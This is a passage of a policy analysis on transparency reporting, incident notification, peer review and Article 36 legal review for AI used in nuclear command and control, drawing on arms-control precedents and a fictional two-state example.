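The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution invited nuclear-weapon states to share information on human control voluntarily, but set no date or form. Its most demanding provision urged them to publish policies "operationalizing" human control as well as affirming it, so a government that took this seriously would have to describe some procedures.

The Future of Life Institute wants the P5 to publish nuclear doctrines that cover AI. It also proposes regular technical meetings on whether states are keeping to agreed principles, and a meeting of senior military leaders every two years. It concedes that demanding any transparency about algorithms may be "utopian", and would leave that for the distant future. Su and colleagues suggest that each state declare its strategy for integrating AI. Governments usually issue a new doctrine or strategy only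 when they want to announce something, so these documents are closer to one-off declarations than to reports.

Other proposals concern communication about specific events. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends starting with voluntary exchanges on principles of human control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and standard procedures for communicating about AI incidents. The Future of Life Institute proposes that states contact one another quickly if AI in NC3 malfunctions, or if they are in any doubt. Su and colleagues suggest dedicated hotlines, which they think could be especially relevant to India and Pakistan.

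None of these proposals sets a date for a written report or lists what it should contain. The UN may produce something more specific. Its disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), said in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* that an advisory board was looking for ways to strengthen transparency measures and develop new ones, including for emerging technologies.

### Four existing arrangements

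The closest precedents are the Hague Code, the information returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, the data exchange under the American–Russian New START treaty, and the Vienna Document on conventional forces in Europe. The Hague Code figures below come from Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*. The figures on the Biological Weapons Convention returns come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

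| Arrangement | Regular report | Notice of events | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code (political) | Yearly: missile and space-launch policy, with the number and general class of launches | Before each launch | About a third of states filed in 2005, and more than two thirds a few years later |
| Biological Weapons Convention (binding treaty, but the returns rest on a later political agreement) | Yearly, by 15 April: laboratories, biodefence, disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants | None | 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024; the treaty has 189 parties |
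| New START (binding, expired February 2026) | Every six months: numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers | Movements, conversions and other changes | Both parties, until 2023 |
| Vienna Document (political) | Yearly: forces and major equipment | At least 42 days before large exercises | 57 states, though Russia stopped filing after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine |

Late reports are common. By 11 August 2025, almost four months after the deadline, 101 parties had filed their annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and another seven filed in the following month. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises governments that a late return is much better than none. This advice is sensible for a list of laboratories, which changes slowly, but would be less so for an AI treaty if the missing report concerned a model that had been filtering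 missile warnings since the previous spring.

Notifications can also come too late to be useful. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (nonproliferation.eu) records an American complaint that China gave only a few hours' notice of a missile test, with too few details. China does not belong to the Hague Code, so it broke no commitment under it. But a treaty that required only "advance notice" would also allow such short and incomplete notifications, so drafters should set a minimum notice period and specify what each notice must contain.

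Empty reports result partly from making reporting easy. In 2004 the Hague Code's members introduced a "nil form", a short declaration meant to encourage more states to file. Participation then rose, especially among countries without ballistic missiles. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying a similar step-by-step approach, promoted by Japan, in which a state starts with the forms it has the information for and adds the rest later. CBW Events describes a dilemma in which shorter forms may attract more returns with less information in them, while longer ones may discourage governments from filing.

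An AI treaty would face this dilemma in a milder form. Many members of the Hague Code have no missiles to declare, but every nuclear-armed state has a warning and command process that it could describe. A party that writes "no AI" should still have to say who confirms a warning and who can order a launch. The number of reports filed would be a poor measure of success. If eight nuclear-armed states filed and Russia didn't, participation would be 89%, but the treaty would have failed to cover one of the two largest arsenals.

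False reports are the most serious problem, and how much they matter depends on what outsiders can see. The Hague Code has no verification mechanism, but some members independently monitor others' compliance, and open sources cover most launches, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Questions about HCoC* (2015). Lying about a launch is difficult because rockets are bright and loud. New START went further by letting each side inspect the other's bases, so inspectors could check declared numbers against the actual missiles.

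The biological returns are a closer match for software, since a weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory from outside. The Soviet Union began filing returns in 1987 while running a huge secret biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was from a defector in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. The false returns didn't expose the programme, but they left Moscow with a written record to explain once other evidence appeared. Modern returns still lack the detail needed to judge compliance, and Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, add that few people analyse them.

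A state can also mislead without quite lying. Under the Vienna Document, a country has to invite observers to an exercise if at least 13,000 troops take part. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that about 12,700 would join their Zapad exercise, and Western governments thought the real number was far higher. Any numerical threshold in an AI treaty would encourage the same behaviour. If states had to report only incidents that lasted more than five minutes, they would record many longer incidents as lasting four.

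New START had the best record of the four for most of its life. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data, and the United States later withheld its own. The legal obligation did not keep the exchange going once relations had collapsed. But each side knew at once that the reports had stopped, and missing reports would have been easier to excuse under a voluntary arrangement.

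### A one-page report from a fictional state

The sample form below is the second report from Calderia, a fictional nuclear-armed state with silo-based missiles, radars and warning satellites.

| Field | Calderia's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Functions that use AI | *Early warning:* one trained model filters radar tracks. *Planning:* language models summarise intelligence reports. *Decision support:* one tool that compares possible responses, on trial and not in operational use. *Transmitting and carrying out orders:* none. |
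| 2. Points of human approval | A duty officer confirms every warning before it goes to the command centre, and can see satellite data that the model has not processed. A planning officer signs each summary and labels it as AI-assisted. Only the head of government can order nuclear use. No system acts if a person fails to answer. |
| 3. Testing | A unit independent of the developer tested the radar model before installation and once afterwards. The tests included decoys, jamming and a damaged sensor. Duty crews took part in one. The model met the national standard. |
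| 4. Incidents | Two. Each time the model classed space debris as a possible missile and the duty officer rejected the warning. Alert levels did not change. |
| 5. Changes since the last report | A new radar model entered service in June. One duty officer now confirms each warning; last year two did. |

The last field is probably the most valuable to a rival. It shows that Calderia has halved the number of people who check a warning. Calderia may be short of staff, or it may want faster warnings because it is moving towards launch on warning. A rival can't tell which from the report, but its diplomats would know exactly what to ask, and even a vague answer would be informative.

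The rival can also work out that AI probably influences what the head of government hears. No AI transmits orders, but language models summarise the intelligence that planners use, so anything the summaries leave out could also be missing from what a human briefer tells the leader. The rival should also ask whether the trial of the tool described as "on trial" would continue in a crisis.

The incidents are harder to interpret, because two false alarms could come from a very good model or a very bad one, depending on how many objects it examined. Calderia also leaves out whether they happened before or after June, which a rival would need to know to judge the new model. The field would be better if it required dates and a rough count of the warnings that officers reviewed. Even then, it would cover only errors that Calderia noticed. If the model discarded a real missile test by a third country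 and nobody checked, no incident would appear.

Even if Calderia filled in the form perfectly, other gaps would remain. A rival couldn't tell how many seconds the officer has, whether the officer looks at the satellite data, how strict the national standard is, or what AI the intelligence agency used before its reports reached the planners. It also couldn't tell whether any of the entries were true.

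Some entries are more believable than others, though. Calderia has an obvious reason to claim that a person approves everything, and much less reason to invent two false alarms or the loss of an officer. A government might admit to something minor to seem honest, but it would still have told its rivals about a weakness. States will stop making such admissions if others use them as accusations. Aviation regulators have a similar problem with pilots' mistakes, and some give pilots who report them limited protection from penalties. A treaty could likewise provide that reporting an incident is not evidence of a breach.

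Completing the form would also help Calderia's own government, because the defence ministry would have to ask the radar operators, planning staff and contractors what they were running. CBW Events makes this point about the biological returns, which bring together ministries that rarely discuss the subject and show whether a government knows what is happening under its own control. Nuclear command may have the same need, because the Future of Life Institute found a lack of clarity within each P5 country about how AI might enter it.

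### How often, and what cannot wait

A yearly report seems about right for procedures, which military organisations change slowly. It is too infrequent for software, which engineers can replace overnight, but a report for every update would make important changes hard to find among routine ones. A reasonable compromise is an annual report plus a notice of any change that removes a point of human approval or gives AI a new function. States should send that notice before the change takes effect, so that others can ask about it in time. Calderia's rivals would then have learned about the missing officer months earlier.

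The parties should also set a date for revising the form. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention last changed theirs in 2011, and an AI form written then would have had no field for language models.

States would need to report an incident faster if another state might see its effects. During a false alarm in November 1979, American military aircraft took off. The press soon reported the alarm, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain. If Soviet forces had noticed the aircraft at the time, an immediate call would have mattered far more than an explanation days later.

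A treaty could therefore set two deadlines. If an AI error leads a state to raise its alert level, move nuclear forces or launch aircraft, its officers should tell the other parties through a hotline as soon as they recognise the error. If duty officers catch an error before it causes any visible reaction, they could leave it for the annual report. This would extend the notification duty in the 1971 American–Soviet agreement. The main difficulty is that officers in the middle of a false alarm don't yet know it is false, and a rival may not believe a reassuring call while aircraft are taking off.

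Advance notice is useful for exercises that send out mobile launchers, put bombers in the air or produce unusual radio traffic, especially if AI sets the pace. It would add little for a war game that takes place entirely on screens, which cannot alarm anyone who doesn't know about it. The Vienna Document's 42-day notice period would be a good starting point, but its exception for exercises that surprise the troops themselves would not, because those exercises are the most likely to look like preparations for an attack. States would need to give at least a short notice as such an exercise begins.

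A government planning an attack could also give notice of an exercise to disguise its preparations. The duty to answer questions about unusual activity works only if the state being asked wants to reassure the other. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border. Russia didn't explain them within the 48 hours allowed, and invaded later that month.

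### The 2023 exercise and what followed it

In a project for the US State Department, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, asked officials and AI researchers what measures might build confidence around AI in nuclear command and control. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes two workshops and a table-top exercise. In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries, and AI had a larger role in each round. The exercise began with a first AI system and a rival's attempt to match it, moved on to merged data and decision support, and then added attacks on the decision support and AI targeting.

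The players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. Some were willing to leave AI tools running during the crisis to see how well they performed, but not to act on the results. Some also suggested telling the adversary that the systems were still in research and development. On a reporting form, Calderia could truthfully list its response tool as "on trial" while advisers read its output in a real crisis, or keep the label for years after the trial had effectively ended. The form should therefore require states to say who can see a trial system's output and when the trial will finish.

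The exercise also showed that AI researchers and policymakers used "explainable" differently. The researchers were referring to technical methods for examining how a model reached its answer, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the answer to them. If states had to report whether each system was explainable, two states could both write "yes" and mean different things.

Wehsener and colleagues arranged the resulting proposals on twelve scales by how much effort and international cooperation they need. The scale for crisis communication starts with an ambassador messaging a counterpart on WhatsApp about an incident and ends with a hotline connecting the American, Russian and Chinese presidents. The one for testing runs from an American official's promise of internal standards to a multilateral agreement with inspections. The scales don't measure how much each proposal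 would reduce risk, and none of them includes a regular written report.

The exercise is a good source of ideas but weak evidence that any of them would work, because the players proposed measures without trying them out in the game. Russia and China had largely stayed away from such discussions, so the project also couldn't show how either would interpret an American report.

A newer exercise by the same institute did not fill these gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) describes the meeting, held in Washington in April 2025, where about sixty officials, technical experts and others discussed warning, targeting and decision support in four imagined futures, including an AI arms race and a world of "human controlled stability". The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, concluded that "we continue to lack mechanisms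 for establishing credibility, signaling, and transparency". A direct test would be fairly cheap. Organisers could give teams a series of reports from a fictional rival, some of them false, and see whether the teams' estimates of the rival's systems became more accurate or only more confident.

### Secrecy and deception

Critics can argue that reporting would help an enemy if the reports were honest and mislead everyone else if they were not. Calderia's form illustrates the first danger. An attacker would learn from it that a single officer now stands between the radar model and the command centre, that the model is new, and which tests it had passed. The attacker could then look for conditions missing from the list of tests. Players in the 2023 exercise worried that sharing too much about testing could help adversaries improve their own systems.

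The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that states can describe their procedures without describing their systems. Calderia doesn't name its model, its supplier, its training data or the location of its radars. Technical participants in the 2023 project thought that states could adopt open standards for testing without revealing sensitive methods. The United States has also operated for decades with its procedures publicly known, including the requirement for two kinds of sensor, the sequence of conference calls and the president's use of codes.

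This reply is convincing for the United States but less so for states that rely on ambiguity. A country with a small arsenal may want its rivals to be unsure how quickly it can respond. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it couldn't file even a blank form without abandoning that policy. Procedures can also be sensitive. If Calderia reported that its officers had ninety seconds to confirm a warning, an attacker would know how long it needed to keep them confused.

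Confidential tiers would help with some of this. A treaty could divide the information by reader:

- Everyone could read the list of functions that use AI and the statement of who must approve what.
- The other parties could read the full form, including tests and changes.
- A state that an incident had directly affected could receive the details of that incident.

Each part of this has a precedent. Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are public only if the submitting state consents, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. Members of the Hague Code exchange declarations on a restricted website. The New START parties published their totals but kept the detailed data between themselves.

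If reports are confidential, outside researchers can't read them and find errors. Shearer and colleagues list restricted access as one reason the biological returns have achieved less than they might. Confidentiality also wouldn't protect Calderia from the reader it fears most, its nuclear-armed rival, which is a party to the treaty and would receive the full form. Calderia could withhold a fact from that rival, but then the fact couldn't reassure it. The tiers would help keep information from terrorists, criminals and curious third countries, but each state would still have to limit the full form to what it could bear its worst enemy knowing.

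The remaining problem is deception. A government could let software choose its targets and report that people choose them, which might falsely reassure other states. Military planners are unlikely to be so trusting, and the larger risk may be that politicians cite a rival's clean reports as a reason to stop looking for other evidence. A binding duty to report might deter such lies somewhat, since a false report would itself be a breach and an official would have to sign it, though the Soviet returns show that officials will sign false reports. Still, a state that files nothing is no more honest than one that files a lie, and it gives other governments less to compare with what they learn from defectors, leaked contracts and their own intelligence.

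## Peer review of national safeguards

After reading Calderia's report, its rivals would still have questions that can't be answered on a form. In a peer review, experts from other states examine a government's report or safeguards, question the people responsible and suggest improvements. Governments already review one another this way on civil nuclear safety, development aid and money laundering. A treaty on AI in NC3 could use the same method, though its reviewers would see much less than reviewers in those fields usually do.

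People use "review", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, so a treaty would have to separate them:

| Method | Who examines | What they do | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The state itself | Describe and judge its own safeguards | The state |
| Audit | Auditors independent of the unit they examine, often from the same state | Check systems and records against a set standard | Usually the state |
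| Peer review | Experts from other states | Question the state's account and suggest improvements | The host, within agreed rules |
| Inspection | Inspectors with a right of entry | Collect evidence on compliance | The treaty |

A peer review produces advice, and the state under review often has to agree to the findings. Governments therefore accept peer review more readily than inspection, but it is weaker evidence that they are keeping their obligations.

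### What a state would examine first

Foreign experts can't examine a whole nuclear command system from scratch, so they would start with the state's own findings. The broadest national exercise is a fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, defines these safeguards broadly to include limits on the president's sole authority and devices to destroy a missile launched by mistake. More familiar examples, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, are coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon.

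In the American model, the government or Congress orders a review and sets its scope. An independent group looks for weaknesses and recommends changes, and the government decides which to make. In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons.

Thirty years later, Congress ordered a similar review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Pentagon said the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that assess warnings of attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which worked with Congress on the requirement, reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. It gives no findings, so it is unclear what the reviewers concluded about AI or what changed as a result, and foreign experts would have to start by asking. Andreasen notes that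 a copy of the 1992 commission's final report is now in an online archive. At least some of this material can therefore become public over time.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants fail-safe reviews to take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed, that human judgement would stay central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. These assumptions are doubtful for a model that learned its behaviour from data and has never encountered a real attack. Reviewers can check that an ordinary program's code does what its specification requires, but for a trained model they would also have to test it on unfamiliar cases, watch crews use it and repeat the exercise after each major update. The team would need both nuclear operators and AI developers, because few people in either group understand the other's work.

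The Future of Life Institute suggests narrower reviews, in which each country regularly audits the AI systems in its NC3 against agreed principles and safety standards. An auditor could establish whether Calderia's radar model passed every required test. Fail-safe reviewers would also examine whether those were the right tests and whether a tired officer would notice when the model was wrong. This wider review matters because a system can fail even when each part works, as the American warning system did in 1979 when a training tape reached it.

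Supporters of fail-safe reviews stress that a state can start one on its own. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (February 2026), a joint statement by the European Leadership Network and four other groups, described stronger national safeguards as "not requiring any negotiation, treaty, or verification". One of the groups was Chinese, and the signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army. The only signatory listed under Russia was an independent researcher, although a former Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, had signed a similar statement in 2023.

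A country can review its own safeguards without negotiating with its rivals, but this gives them nothing to examine. The networks behind the statement have held workshops on fail-safe with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, and agreed a summary of each, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Participants discussed the idea of reviewing safeguards, but nobody opened a national review to foreign experts. A treaty could require each party to conduct a fail-safe review every few years and give the others an unclassified summary to question.

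### How states review nuclear power stations

The largest relevant example of peer review is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty on civil nuclear power stations that took effect in 1996. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), a review has four main stages:

1. **National report.** Each party assesses its own performance and posts the result on a restricted database at least seven and a half months before the meeting.
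2. **Written questions.** Any party can question any report until four months before the meeting. The state should answer at least a month before it.
3. **Country group.** The parties divide into groups that mix large and small nuclear programmes, partly by drawing lots. Each state presents its report to its group and takes questions. The officers who run a group come from countries outside it.
4. **Findings.** The group agrees a report on each member by consensus. It can record a "Good Practice" for others to copy, an "Area of Good Performance", a "Challenge" (a difficult task or a weakness) or a "Suggestion" (an action needed to carry out the convention better). The state's next review covers what it did about earlier Challenges and Suggestions.

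Eighty-seven of the 98 parties attended the latest meeting, in April 2026, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). They included every nuclear-armed state except Israel, which has signed but not ratified the convention, and North Korea, which is not a party. A Pakistani official presided, and India took part. Thirteen parties filed no report, and eleven, including China, filed late. A third of the parties asked no written questions. The others asked 5,481, and governments answered 96% of them on time.

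That is a lot of detailed questioning, and much of it would be new to nuclear command. The findings are harder to interpret. The groups recorded 22 Good Practices, 207 Areas of Good Performance, 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions, so they gave praise about four times as often as they suggested an improvement. These counts don't show whether any power station became safer. Many of the Challenges come from the reviewed states themselves. Each state also belongs to the group that has to agree on the findings about it, so it can resist criticism, although the group should record disagreements. The groups graded states differently despite a checklist meant to prevent this.

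The war between two members, Russia and Ukraine, also complicated the meeting. Russia tried to report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station, which Russian forces occupy. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this as a threat to the integrity of the whole process. The parties put their disagreements on record and still adopted the summary report by consensus. It is encouraging that technical review survived, but a forum of 98 parties has plenty of other business to keep it going during a dispute, and a review among three or four nuclear-armed states would have much less.

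Civilian nuclear power is also more open to public scrutiny than nuclear command. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with an industry body, and anyone can read it. No nuclear command has a comparable civilian regulator that publishes its findings.

### Six reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and some of its members have tried voluntary peer reviews instead. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) describes all six reviews held between 2013 and 2022.

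| Host | What the visitors examined | Who came | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | Laboratory safety and security rules, export controls, training; two laboratories | Experts from nine states, including China, India and the United States | Useful for transparency, though some wanted formal verification instead |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, 2015 | Parts of one another's annual returns, then five facilities | Only the three hosts | Safety standards adequate in all three |
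| Germany, 2016 | A military microbiology institute | Over 20 people from 21 states | Work consistent with Germany's obligations |
| Morocco, 2017 | Handling of dangerous pathogens; five institutions | 16 experts, from ten states and the convention's support unit | Advice to list dangerous materials and set up a body across ministries |
| Georgia, 2018 | A public health laboratory | 19 experts from 17 states, plus three observers | Nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes |
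| Kyrgyzstan, 2022 | A draft biosafety law and needs for assistance | Five states and several international bodies | Advice on the law and help in preparing a request for assistance |

Forty-three states took part in at least one review. The Moroccan and Kyrgyz reviews led to the most practical follow-up. A year after the visit to Morocco, the country's National Institute of Hygiene and the US State Department held a seminar to plan how to carry out the recommendations. Both reviews dealt largely with laws and procedures, which a government can discuss without revealing much.

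Germany's peer review exercise is the nearest precedent for opening a military site. Ten visitors toured the institute, where they could examine equipment, ask to see documents and interview staff. Ten others monitored the exercise itself. This second team would be worth copying in reviews of NC3, because it could record which requests the host refused while the first team concentrated on the safeguards.

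The Georgian review is the best test of whether a visit can answer an accusation. The month before, Russia's defence ministry had accused the Lugar Center in Tbilisi of secret American biological weapons work. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) records that Georgia invited every party to the convention. Visitors had access to the whole site, including rooms used by an American army research institute, and four of them entered the most secure laboratory. A Malaysian expert led the drafting of their report, and the hosts took no part in it. No Russian expert came, and Russia went on making the accusation for years. The visit may have reassured open-minded states, but it couldn't persuade a government that stayed away and may have had political reasons to remain unconvinced.

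Some members of the convention object that the host chooses the subject, the guests and what they see. Espona adds that it is hard to tell whether the reviews had lasting effects, and suggests agreeing on measures of success in advance. For NC3, one simple measure would be how many recommendations the host had adopted two years later.

### Who would review NC3, and what they would see

A state under review would show the least to its rivals, whose approval would count the most. It could show allies more. The United States and Britain already share a pool of submarine-launched missiles, for example, so American experts might examine British procedures closely without learning much new. But Russia would give little weight to their approval.

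A mixed panel could be the best compromise. It might include a rival, an ally and a chair from a country without nuclear weapons. The chair would manage the discussion and wouldn't need secret material. The nuclear safety rule that officers come from outside the group would also suit this treaty. Drawing lots would work poorly because there are only nine nuclear-armed states, and a treaty between two of them would leave each with only one possible reviewer among the parties.

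The safest material to show is written procedure, such as who confirms a warning and what happens if that person is absent. Reviewers could go further and examine how the host tests its models. They could also watch those tests on a stand-in, a model that does a similar job to the secret one but is trained on public or invented data. For example, the reviewers could hide a fault in the stand-in by mislabelling one type of rocket in its training data, then see whether the host's testers find it. If the testers do, their method can detect that sort of fault. This wouldn't show that they use the same method on the real model, or that the real model would pass.

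The panel could publish one page listing the dates, the reviewers' nationalities, the subjects covered, the requests the host refused and the number of recommendations it accepted. The other parties could receive the full findings. The Financial Action Task Force, whose money-laundering reviews inspired the French proposal for biology, is much tougher. It publishes its assessments and lists countries with weak controls, which can make foreign banks wary of them. Nuclear command has no equivalent of those banks, so a critical review would have to rely on embarrassment and on officials who already wanted the change.

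### Shared tests and an agency to run them

Calderia reported that its radar model met "the national standard", which gives a foreign reader almost no information. The Future of Life Institute proposes international standards for testing AI in NC3, including agreed levels of performance. Su and colleagues also want safety standards and oversight mechanisms to support principles on reliability testing.

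States would find it much easier to agree on how to test than on a pass mark. They could require the practices Calderia reported, such as independent testing with decoys, jamming and duty crews, and require repeat tests after a major change. An attacker would learn from a pass mark how often a model is allowed to fail. The same mark would also mean different things for a country with many sensors and a country with few.

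Negotiators couldn't borrow a finished AI standard from civil nuclear power. In 2026, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety named AI as one of their common issues and said that its regulation was still evolving in many countries. Their concerns about validation, data quality and how people work with the software are close to those about NC3, so civilian regulators and military testers could at least compare methods.

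The Future of Life Institute also proposes an intergovernmental agency that would recommend standards, suggest common measures for testing, train people and convene summits. The P5 would found it and might later open it to others. If governments resisted, the agency could begin with joint training only.

In nuclear safety reviews, the IAEA runs the database and supports the meetings, while the member states judge each other's reports. An NC3 agency could similarly be useful without seeing secrets, by scheduling reviews, training reviewers and maintaining the stand-in models. Each government would suspect the others of planting something in those models, so the models' code and training data should be open to all members.

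Founding the agency among the P5 would leave out India and Pakistan. States also have little interest in creating new institutions, and Mexico ruled one out when it proposed its General Assembly resolution. A few officials attached to an existing organisation would probably be enough for the first reviews.

### Two rivals review a two-source rule

Suppose Calderia and its rival Orsenia, also fictional, agree to review one safeguard that both have, a rule that a warning needs two independent sources before it goes to the head of government. They exchange the text of their rules and answer written questions. Each then sends four experts for two days to the other's training centre, where crews work through invented alarms on a stand-in system.

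Calderia's crews use radar tracks filtered by a model and satellite data that no model has processed. Orsenia's experts accept that a fault in the model can't corrupt the satellite data. But they notice that both appear on one display, run by a computer that also runs training exercises. An exercise could therefore show matching false data for both sources, much as the training tape did in 1979. They suggest a separate display for the satellite data, with no connection to the training system.

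Orsenia also has radars and satellites, but one model merges their data and shows the crew a single confidence score, so the crew effectively has one source instead of two. Calderia's experts find a worse problem in an exception to the two-source rule. The crew may rely on one sensor if the other is out of service, and the merging software determines whether a sensor is out of service. A single fault in that software could produce a false warning of an attack and also remove the check that should have caught it. The experts suggest that a person should decide whether a sensor is out of service, using information from the sensor's own operators.

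The two teams could find these problems by asking questions that don't reveal how well any sensor performs:

- Do the two sources use different kinds of sensor?
- Do data from each source reach a person without passing through the same software?
- Does a person or a program decide that a sensor is out of service?
- Can training data appear on a live display, and how would a crew recognise it?
- Does the leader learn that the sources disagree?
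- How often do crews practise with sources that disagree?
- Who repeats the tests after an update, and do they finish before the new version goes live?
- Has anyone waived the rule in the past year?

The teams would not ask about detection range, gaps in coverage, false alarm rates, the effect of jamming or how many seconds a crew needs. Some of those facts matter a great deal. For example, a second source gives little protection if it raises false alarms every hour, and reviewers who know only the procedure can't rule that out.

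### Spying, leniency and staged visits

Orsenia's generals might object that Calderia's experts will report straight to their own intelligence service, and the generals would probably be right. The best reply is that Calderia has its own reason to want Orsenia's warnings to be accurate, since it would suffer if Orsenia launched by mistake. As the host, Orsenia also decides which questions to answer.

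This reply works for most peacetime errors, but it fails when the same fact would help an attacker. If Calderia learned that Orsenia's leader never acts until both sources agree, its planners would know that blinding the radars could delay a response. Orsenia could safely disclose that its leader is told when the sources disagree, but it should not disclose what the leader does next. The review has also exposed a flaw that Orsenia may need months to fix, and Calderia could exploit it in the meantime. Orsenia would be wiser to have its own auditors and its allies review the rule first, fix any flaws they find, and only then invite Calderia to review it.

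Allies, however, may go easy on each other. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an account by the Lithuanian regulator VATESI of its 2026 nuclear safety review, dwells on good practices and areas of good performance, and adds that all participants agreed Lithuania was meeting its obligations. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were also satisfied with one another's laboratory safety. All of these countries may deserve the praise, but a reader can't tell whether their systems are well run or their reviewers were just being polite.

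Review by allies is a good way to find faults. Allies have a strong interest in honesty, because one country's mistaken launch could bring retaliation on all of them, and they can criticise in private, with access that no rival would get. Allied review does much less to reassure a rival, who sees only the polite public version. A mixed panel that could publish dissenting opinions would be more convincing, but a host worried about dissent could decline to invite such a panel.

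The hardest problem is that reviewers may see only what the host has staged. They can make staging more difficult by choosing the crew from a duty roster, picking the alarm themselves and interviewing staff separately. Even a staged demonstration has some value, because the crew learns the correct procedure by rehearsing it.

But software reviewers have little they can check the host's declarations against. The visitors to Georgia could check the size of the laboratories, the number of staff and the types of pathogen against Georgia's annual return. A visitor to Orsenia's training centre cannot tell whether the command bunker runs the same model, or whether engineers will replace it the following week. Somebody would have to inspect the operational software to confirm that the two match, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly offered to let a rival do that.

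## Independent legal review

Lawyers can assess whether a state could use a system without breaking international law, while a rival's experts can assess whether its safeguards work. Many governments already have a duty to review new weapons for legality. But that duty has gaps for nuclear weapons and software, and the reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, so a treaty on AI in NC3 would need its own legal review requirement.

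### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' rules on war. A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that party.

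Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, argues that the duty to review a weapon begins with the first study, when a light review is enough, and becomes more demanding during development. A state that buys a weapon has to review it too. According to Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the buyer can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or of another government. A nuclear command that adapted a commercial language model would be in the same position.

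Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and can approve the weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed in good weather but does much worse at high speed in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for when to use it.

Article 36 lets each state choose its reviewers. Lawand compared the published procedures and found that Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the job to senior military lawyers. Parties can ask one another how their procedures work, but they don't have to publish the results of their reviews and often classify them. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol.

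### Which nuclear-armed states have the duty

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The dates below come from the entry *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in the Treaty Database, which the Dutch government maintains. The information on reviews comes from Buchan and Lawand.

| State | Protocol I | Statement on nuclear weapons | Weapons reviews |
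|---|---|---|---|
| China | Joined 1983 | None; its one declaration concerns extradition | Little public information |
| North Korea | Joined 1988 | None | Little public information |
| Russia | Ratified 1989, as the Soviet Union | None on ratification | Little public information |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1998 | The Protocol's new rules cover only conventional weapons | Yes, under defence ministry instructions |
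| France | Joined 2001 | The Protocol concerns only conventional weapons | Yes, under defence ministry instructions |
| United States | Signed 1977, never ratified | On signing, that the Protocol's rules do not regulate nuclear weapons | Yes, as national policy |
| Pakistan | Signed 1977, never ratified | Not a party | Little public information |
| Israel | Never signed | Not a party | Yes, apparently as national policy |
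| India | Never signed | Not a party | Little public information |

The British statement, in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, is narrower than the French one. Britain excluded nuclear weapons from "the rules introduced by the Protocol", which leaves older rules in place, whereas France described the whole Protocol as "exclusively concerning conventional weapons". The British government drew the House of Commons' attention to the exclusion on the day of ratification (UK Parliament, 1998). Belgium and Germany, whose aircraft would deliver American nuclear bombs in a war, made statements similar to Britain's.

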